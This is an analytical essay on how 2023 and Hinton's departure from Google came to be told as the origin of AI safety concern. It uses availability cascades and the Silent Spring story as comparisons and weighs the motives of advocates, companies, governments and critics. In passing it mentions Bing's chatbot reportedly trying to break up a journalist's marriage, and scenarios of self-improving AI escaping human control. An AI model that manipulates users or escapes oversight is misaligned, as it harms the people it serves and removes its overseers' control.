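In an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, built the idea on a finding from psychology that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They added that people with little information of their own adopt what others seem to believe, and that people who have doubts keep them quiet to avoid disapproval.

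Both forces were at work at Love Canal. A resident who wept on television about the poisons had not tested the water herself and relied on her neighbours and the news. Anyone who questioned the danger risked being accused of helping a cover-up. Kuran and Sunstein believe that the fear went far beyond the evidence, and they cite a 1982 government study of 6,000 samples that found no contamination.

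Their theory is about beliefs in risks, so applying it to a date stretches it. Dating AI safety to 2000 doesn't hurt anyone's reputation, so the story spreads mainly because writers rely on what others have written. A writer who needs a sentence of background looks up earlier articles, finds Hinton in May 2023 and repeats it. Suppose one newspaper breaks a story and 40 later articles summarise that report or each other. Someone who reads several of them will feel that the history is well established, although only one journalist did the original reporting.

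Some retellings of Hinton's departure simplify what happened. Fortune wrote that he left "specifically" to speak about risk. More than three years later, Lichtenberg used the same word in the same magazine, even though Hinton had publicly contradicted the claim in the meantime. Two uses of a common adverb don't prove copying. Lichtenberg's misdated odds of catastrophe may be another example of simplification. In the week the news broke, Hinton told Lazarus that he didn't want to give a number. When Lazarus pressed him, he offered 50 per cent, as a "very sloppy" summary of what the philosopher Pascal would say when people understand very little. Lichtenberg may have put the later figure of 10 to 20 per cent in the wrong year because it is much better known.

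Kuran and Sunstein also describe the reverse process, in which a popular account makes other information harder to find. A journalist who starts with Hinton has no need to mention Wiener or Yudkowsky, and the next journalist, relying on that article, never hears of them. Cascades can also stay within a group, which could explain why safety researchers repeat the lineage from Turing to Good to Yudkowsky while ethics researchers repeat the story of Gebru's firing. These accounts may be more accurate than the Hinton story, but they probably spread in much the same way. As Lichtenberg points out about Coxon's resignation post, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

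### Rachel Carson and *Silent Spring*

Histories of American environmentalism often begin with one scientist too. In 1962 Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, a book about the harm that DDT and other pesticides do to birds, other wildlife and people. In the familiar account, educated white suburbanites read it and started a movement. In *The Myth of Silent Spring*, Montrie (2018) accepts that Carson's book was important but traces the movement's origins further back.

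In *Prof. Chad Montrie Challenges “The Myth of Silent Spring” in New Book*, an interview with Webster, the historian describes how textile mills in Lowell and Lawrence, Massachusetts, built dams in the early nineteenth century that flooded hay meadows and blocked the fish that many people ate. The mills also poured chemicals into rivers that carried raw sewage, and cholera followed. Montrie says the efforts to control this pollution were effectively the beginning of environmental consciousness in the United States.

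His second example concerns pesticides. He says Carson paid little attention to the Mexican and Mexican-American workers who handled the chemicals, though he doesn't question her science. After her book, growers switched to pesticides that broke down sooner and were safer for consumers, but were more toxic at first and so worse for people in the fields. By the mid-1960s, 71 per cent of migrant farmworkers had symptoms of chemical poisoning. Their union organised a boycott of table grapes and won contracts that restricted pesticide use, with little help from the main environmental organisations.

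Montrie also describes the people of southern Appalachia who came close to winning a federal ban on strip-mining in the early 1970s. When he began his research in 1997, almost nobody outside the mountains seemed to remember them. This suggests that an origin story influences whom people remember afterward. Their campaign came after *Silent Spring*, so it can't show that the environmental movement started earlier.

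Such a story is slow to correct. In *Environmentalism from the bottom up*, a 2019 review of Montrie's book, Vogel still described *Silent Spring* as the work that people often see as the movement's origin. In January 2023, Scott W. Stern complained in the *New Republic* that a new history of environmentalism put too much emphasis on famous figures like Carson.

The farmworkers are the most useful part of the comparison because they show that where a history starts can have practical effects. People who think environmentalism began with readers worried about birds and food may be satisfied with a remedy that protects only birds and food. Whittaker's complaint that Hinton's alarm distracted from present harms is similar.

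Carson assembled evidence in a book that could persuade readers who didn't know who she was, while Hinton gave interviews that drew much of their force from his identity. In that respect, Carson has the better claim to have started a movement.

The people left out of the stories also differ. Mill workers and farmworkers had little money and few ways to reach a national audience, whereas Bostrom had a bestseller and the Center for AI Safety had millions of dollars in grants. A lack of money therefore can't explain why popular writers overlook the older AI safety field.

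Montrie's early date also depends on a broad definition. People in Lowell who wanted clean water had no environmental movement to join, and a critic could say that he has counted them as members retroactively, much as safety researchers did with Wiener. The argument against 2023 doesn't need a broad definition, because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," by Amodei, Olah and their colleagues, was published in 2016.

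### Signs of deliberate promotion

Kuran and Sunstein's theory allows for planned cascades, and they call people who try to start them "availability entrepreneurs". Their main example is Lois Gibbs, who led the Love Canal homeowners. She once took a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol, which she described as "a way of keeping us in the news". This raises the question of whether anyone similarly promoted 2023 as the start of AI safety.

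| Evidence | If the story spread by itself | If somebody promoted it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from before 1 May 2023 | Nothing about when the concern began | Plans to present the departure as a beginning |
| Wording in later articles | Phrases and mistakes from the first news reports | Phrases from press releases or briefings |
| First writers to use the date | People with no link to campaigners or companies | People whom campaigners or companies had briefed or paid |
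| Accounts from late 2023 | Disagreement about who the central figure was | The same central figure from the start |

The little available evidence favors the middle column. Coleman's "growing chorus" came from Metz's article, and at the end of 2023 the Associated Press described the year's alarm without naming Hinton. Nobody seems to have published the messages that would matter most.

Hinton told Thompson that in March 2023 he talked to other people who were frightened of the existential threat, and that they "encouraged me to go public". The timing may also have been deliberate. In the June 2025 podcast episode *Godfather of AI*, he says he left so that he could talk freely at a conference, and MIT Sloan reported on a conference talk he gave two days after the *Times* article. This is evidence that people wanted him to give a warning, but not that anyone wanted the public to think he was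 the first.

Many people in AI safety seem to have been unprepared for Hinton's departure. In the LessWrong discussion *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, one commenter urged the community to contact Hinton "to coordinate messaging", but wasn't sure who should do it and hoped someone was "on it". Another replied that Yudkowsky had already tried on Twitter. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter thought it would be valuable to get Hinton to talk to Paul Christiano for three hours or more. People who had planned his departure would hardly have needed to ask strangers for an introduction, although a few friends could have planned it without telling anyone on these forums.

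## Who gains from a 2023 beginning

A group can benefit from the 2023 founding story without having started it. People who suspect a motive usually point to AI safety advocates, AI companies or governments, but critics of AI safety also stand to gain. Showing that any of these groups caused the story to spread would require evidence that its members themselves dated concern about AI safety to 2023, preferably before journalists did.

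### AI safety advocates

In early 2023 AI safety advocates badly needed a respected spokesman. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed the previous November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In January Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, apologised for a mid-1990s email to a mailing list in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racist slur. He called the email disgusting, but many readers, including some effective altruists, found the apology evasive.

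Hinton had nothing to do with either affair, and at least some advocates immediately recognised what they could gain from him. Five days after the *Times* article, Leslie (2023) wrote in *Better Call Geoff* that Hinton "can’t be dismissed as an alarmist" and called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. The LessWrong commenter who wanted to coordinate messaging with Hinton gave a similar reason in *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, writing that Hinton had suddenly become "the most high profile and credible public voice on AI risk".

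Members of the movement had been discussing its image for years. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt collects their forum posts in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk "cannot be the public face" of effective altruism, because only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the same year that supporters of AI risk charities, himself included, should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Jan Kulveit, another member, was uncomfortable with this and wrote in 2018 that the gap between the movement's public material and its core beliefs reminded him somewhat of "a conspiracy or a church".

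Weiss-Blatt makes a fair case that some effective altruists used global poverty to attract recruits. But they advised keeping AI in the background, which is nearly the opposite of wanting Hinton on television. They gave this advice in posts written years before he left Google, and none of the posts proposes presenting the worry about AI as new.

The newsletter Ben's Bites summarises Weiss-Blatt's complaint that advocacy groups use surveys to find which phrases alarm people. "Dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) adds that the Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people concerned with existential risk. Political parties and health charities also test their messages, and neither the surveys nor the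 grant involves a claim about when the worry began.

AI safety advocates had good reason not to want a 2023 beginning. Their authority depends partly on having studied the problem before others, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares's American publisher advertises their "decades" of work. Advocates wanted Hinton's support, which was just as useful if people knew he was a latecomer.

Some advocates treat 2023 as a high point. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson credits the extinction statement with bringing the issue to the forefront, but complains that existential risk then mostly dropped out of major media. Others think publicity was never the most important factor. In a post there about Open Philanthropy's grants, lukeprog attributes most concrete progress to "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years".

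If advocates hoped that Hinton would separate AI safety from effective altruism, the separation was brief. By October 2023, Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* had quoted reports that Open Philanthropy had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI and biosecurity researchers at Washington think tanks. The movement has also needed that separation less since then. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* describes a revival based on well-placed investments in AI.

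### AI companies and the charge of marketing

Dating concern about AI risk to 2023 helps the companies, because they then appear to have noticed a new danger and spoken up. Their conduct is harder to defend if the concern goes back to their founding, since that would mean they spent years building something their own leaders thought might be catastrophic.

There is little evidence that the companies promoted the more flattering version. The closest is Sunak's recollection that three chief executives told him in May 2023 that their technology was improving faster than they had expected. But Altman had joked on Twitter that February about Yudkowsky's part in OpenAI's founding, and he had talked publicly about the danger long before. Weiss-Blatt's April 2023 Techdirt article, *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, quotes a 2016 interview in which Altman said that his friends talk about the end of the world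 when they get drunk, that an attack by AI was one of their most popular scenarios, and that he had prepared with guns, gold, gas masks and land in Big Sur.

Anthropic has even less reason to want a 2023 beginning, because its claim to be the careful company depends on its founders having left OpenAI over questions about AI safety more than two years earlier.

Before Hinton's departure became public, critics accused the companies of using fear as marketing. The columnist Brian Merchant wrote in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power was good marketing for a man in Altman's job. The Los Angeles Times article *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) repeated the line on the day of the extinction statement.

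Weiss-Blatt explains how this could work by comparing it with the alarm about disinformation on Facebook. Critics who said that Facebook could make anyone believe anything were also describing what an advertiser would like to buy. Similarly, a warning that OpenAI's product might become superintelligent could attract investors and job applicants.

The extinction statement drew further accusations. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why people would keep improving a technology that frightened them so much. She quoted Emily Bender, who compared the signatories to the fake monsters in *Scooby-Doo* and said they wanted to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Weiss-Blatt had already written in Techdirt that Altman was at least using his apocalyptic talk to sell actual products, whereas for some activists "AI panic is their product".

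A separate charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In May 2023, just after Altman had asked the Senate to require licences, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected something like this, according to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper noted that Facebook had also asked for regulation and was then included when legislators wrote the laws. Suppose that a licence costs $5 million in testing and paperwork for each model. A company that spends $100 million on a model would pay an extra 5 per cent, but a start-up with $5 million in the bank could not enter the market, so the established company could gain more from reduced competition than it spent on the licence.

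Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes the journalist Natasha Lomas, who pointed out that the statement did not call for a pause, which would have risked freezing OpenAI's lead. It called on policymakers to focus on reducing risks, while OpenAI was paying for experiments in how the public might help steer AI. Lomas was right that OpenAI gave up very little by signing. But the statement also did not mention licences, so it did not promote the rule that would have helped the company most.

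### Replies to the charge

Many of the signatories, including the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the former Nepalese prime minister Baburam Bhattarai, had no AI company to promote. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the companies' largest training runs. He told Sullivan, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, that the wording was "a tent large enough to include me" because it sounds true both to people who think the problem is more or less under control and to people who expect AI to kill everyone by default.

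Hinton is a complicated example because he had left Google but had invested in Aidan Gomez's AI company. If the investment influenced him, it is odd that he campaigned for a view that Gomez publicly called harmful.

These signatures are good evidence against the claim that the statement was only marketing, but companies may still have benefited from it. A signature from Hinton or McKibben made the warning more believable, which could have helped a company that wanted its product to sound powerful.

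The companies' later conduct is mixed evidence about capture. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft, which would be strange if the two had been working together toward regulation since the extinction statement. A defender of the capture theory could answer that companies want rules they can shape and will fight any others.

Some employees at AI companies say their leaders sound less worried in public than in private. Jacob Coxon wrote in September 2026 that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt" and that many executives choose milder words for the press. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected messages from people who agreed with him. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1 per cent higher chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really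 do that once the company went public, and why they had all taken so long to speak.

Thomas's offer is easy to make because nobody can accept it. Shane Legg's 2011 interview is better evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't settle what executives wanted in 2023. They could have been sincere and also aware that a frightening product attracts attention.

AI companies now have trouble saying anything about risk that people will believe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that if the companies say AI will soon be far more powerful, the obvious reply is "Then why are you racing to build it?" If they said nothing, critics could accuse them of hiding the danger. Someone who counts both warnings and silence as evidence of bad faith is no longer testing that suspicion.

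### The Center turns on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published another statement, this one against Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the first. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". It also says the company uses its "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

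Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, who also count more than 1,000 signatures in the first week. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the Center's specific charges:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as one of its main advantages.
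- In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Critics said something close to the first charge about the extinction statement in 2023. Goudarzi's question about why people keep building what they fear now comes from the organisation that collected the signatures for that statement.

Several people signed both statements, including McKibben, Bhattarai and Max Tegmark. Some of the sharpest critics of extinction talk also signed the later one, including Rumman Chowdhury; Émile Torres, a philosopher who had opposed the 2023 statement; and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Robert Wright, who wrote *The God Test*, signed it too, as did Steven Pinker, who in 2023 had complained about charities that pay "techies to fret about AI turning us into paperclips".

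It is hard to see why the Center would attack one of the companies on the eve of the largest share sale in history if it had been a front for them. But the statement can't establish what the Center wanted in 2023, because Anthropic has changed a good deal since then, and its relations with the Center may have changed too. Rival companies could also gain from the statement. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, became an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI in 2023, and Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, signed the statement. A benefit to xAI doesn't prove motive any more than a benefit to OpenAI did three years earlier.

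The Center for AI Safety also took some care over how the campaign looked. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says that the Center "joined" a coalition in signing the statement. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the Center's newsletter that it had led the effort. Both can be true, but "joined" makes the effort sound more spontaneous than it was.

### Governments

A government that did little about AI risk before 2023 has an excuse if nobody had warned it. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, unintentionally supports this excuse in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Kayser-Bril says that official documents, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI.

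He is wrong about the United States if he means the White House report of October 2016. That report describes machines that design ever more intelligent machines until people lose control, and mentions human extinction as the worst outcome. It concludes that sensible policies for the next few years would be the same whether or not the fear was justified.

His claim fits the European Commission better. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act was mostly about particular uses, such as hiring and policing. But that same year, when Sunak was running the Treasury, the British government promised in its AI strategy to take the long-term risk seriously.

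The American and British governments therefore have little basis for claiming ignorance, but they could truthfully say that most experts thought the danger was far off. Hinton himself thought so until 2022, and it is hard to blame ministers for being no more worried than he was.

It is harder to find a government that used the excuse. Officials in 2023 tended to say that the technology had changed and that experts were now alarmed. Sunak could gain more than an excuse, because if the problem was new he could take credit for acting first. His boast that Britain had the world's first AI Safety Institute sounds less impressive to someone who knows about the government's promise two years earlier. The boast was still true, and the fact that he benefited doesn't count against it.

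### Critics who want an industry plot

A critic who wants to dismiss the risk of extinction as hype has good reason to start the history with executives signing a letter. Kayser-Bril does this more openly than most. He compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and agreed to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies have a new tactic, which is to draw attention to future harms instead of casting doubt on present ones, so that discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and only the makers of AI seem able to control it.

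He briefly imagines the chief executives agreeing on this at a secret meeting in spring 2023, then says they more likely noticed how well the story worked and went along with it. The timing gives him some support, because Europe was negotiating the AI Act. Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement that September, praised the companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and afterwards pushed to weaken much of the Act.

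But he gets some of the history wrong. He says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the May statement, when they only signed it. He also complains that executives called for a moratorium in March and then ignored it. That is a fair criticism of Musk, who was reportedly backing his own chatbot soon afterward, but the heads of the leading AI companies had not signed the March letter. Legg was also saying much the same thing in 2011, and Altman in 2015, which a strategy invented in 2023 to distract Europe from the AI Act cannot explain.

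AI ethics researchers don't need this history to make their case. Bender and Gebru published their objections to language models before any of the 2023 letters, and those objections are just as strong if fear of extinction from AI goes back to Alan Turing.

### Weiss-Blatt's account of a funded campaign

Weiss-Blatt blames donors more than companies, and she doesn't think the story began in 2023. Her argument in Weiss-Blatt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* goes roughly as follows:

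1. From 2014, effective altruist organisations gave half a billion dollars to groups working on existential risk from AI. None of that sum went to work on bias, privacy or jobs.
2. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In February 2023 Kevin Roose described how Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to break up his marriage, and newspapers began to compete for alarming headlines.
3. Two groups with wealthy backers, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, then published open letters that received enormous coverage.
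4. Their allies became the experts whom legislators wanted to hear. Tegmark took part in a forum at the US Senate, and Connor Leahy proposed a global "kill switch" for AI at the House of Lords.
5. Governments took up their ideas, particularly Sunak in Britain and Biden in the United States.

A small movement with money and trained staff was ready when the public became alarmed. It took advantage of the moment, as most successful pressure groups do, and needed no secret plan to do so.

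Other reporting supports parts of the argument. POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* found that Open Philanthropy was paying for staff in all three Senate offices that the majority leader had picked to study AI. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that donors worried about AI pay the salaries of fellows at Bloomberg, *TIME*, the *Guardian* and other newsrooms through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. That could well increase coverage, but it doesn't show that the fellows date the worry to 2023.

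Her figures need some care:

| Figure | What it counts | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Grants on existential risk from AI since 2014 | Pays for technical research as well as advocacy |
| Over 90% | Open Philanthropy's share of the Center for AI Safety's money | Consistent with the published grants |
| Nearly 90% | Musk's share of the Future of Life Institute's money | Fits one year's budget, not the institute's whole income |
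| $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion | Later totals that add the institute's $665 million | Money received, not money spent on a campaign |

The figure for Musk's share evidently comes from the institute's 2021 budget, when his foundation gave €3.5 million of €4 million. *Test Information Space*, a page of bookmarks, preserves a post by Weiss-Blatt that gives the later totals. She had found two estimates, $500 million and $883 million, and added $665 million to each. (The first sum is closer to $1.2 billion.) Nearly all of the $665 million was cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, gave in 2021. Musk's known gifts come to about 2 per cent of the $665 million, so he can't have supplied nearly 90 per cent of the institute's money once that sum is included.

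Half a billion dollars over ten years is $50 million a year, less than GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. That is still a lot of money for a field this small, and more than AI ethics groups could hope to raise.

The theory that a funded campaign caused the alarm fits poorly with the timing. Donors had been giving money since 2014, and for eight years the public took little notice. The donations help explain why organisations were ready to publish letters, but not why people suddenly became willing to read them. Weiss-Blatt's own chronology, which starts with new products and Roose's article, suggests that the change just before the alarm was that people could use a chatbot. Concern also seems to have risen before the extinction statement.

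Her account of the year omits Hinton's departure, and a reader complained about this in a comment under the article. The departure contributed at least as much to the founding story as either letter, and a donor would have found it the hardest event to buy. Hinton has said that advocates encouraged him to go public. If they did, that gives her argument some support, but he was already worried, and persuading him to speak is very different from paying him to be worried.

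The signatories were also a mixed group. Some depended on the same donors, including the Center's own staff and Yudkowsky, whose institute Open Philanthropy had funded. Two of the donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also signed. Others were executives with billions of dollars of their own and professors with permanent jobs. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed it, though his blog, Schneier on Security, carries an essay that calls the hype about existential risk "a misguided bet with our future" and connects the ideas behind it with Bankman-Fried. Weiss-Blatt herself concedes that many people who signed the pause letter didn't believe in an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers.

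Somebody could check this by recording which of the 350 or so original signatories had received a grant or a salary from these donors before May 2023. If most had, the statement would look much more like the work of one movement.

Weiss-Blatt's later writing also fits badly with the idea of a successful public campaign. She wrote at the end of 2023 that existential risk had taken over the AI industry, its media coverage and its regulation. According to Reletter's *AI PANIC*, her newsletter has since carried the claim that years of extinction messages "failed to resonate" with the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion after testing messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme for getting them to act, and jobs, relationships and mental health worked better.

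She could reply that the campaign was never aimed at the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) partly supports this, reporting that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions, and that advocates turned to social media videos only recently. This narrower version of her account is the most convincing. It explains the Senate staff and the think tanks well, but it is much weaker at explaining why most Americans grew more concerned than excited about AI, or why journalists start the history with Hinton.

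Politicians have preferred the broad version. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research to blame Americans' distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks cited polls in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent of Americans. Sacks took the gap as a sign that "propaganda money" had worked, but the two countries differ in too many ways for the gap to show that. The blogger Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not what the donors talk about.

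The same suspicion returned when Coxon's resignation post spread in 2026. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, answered that no fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, "the AI industry would have a much better image".
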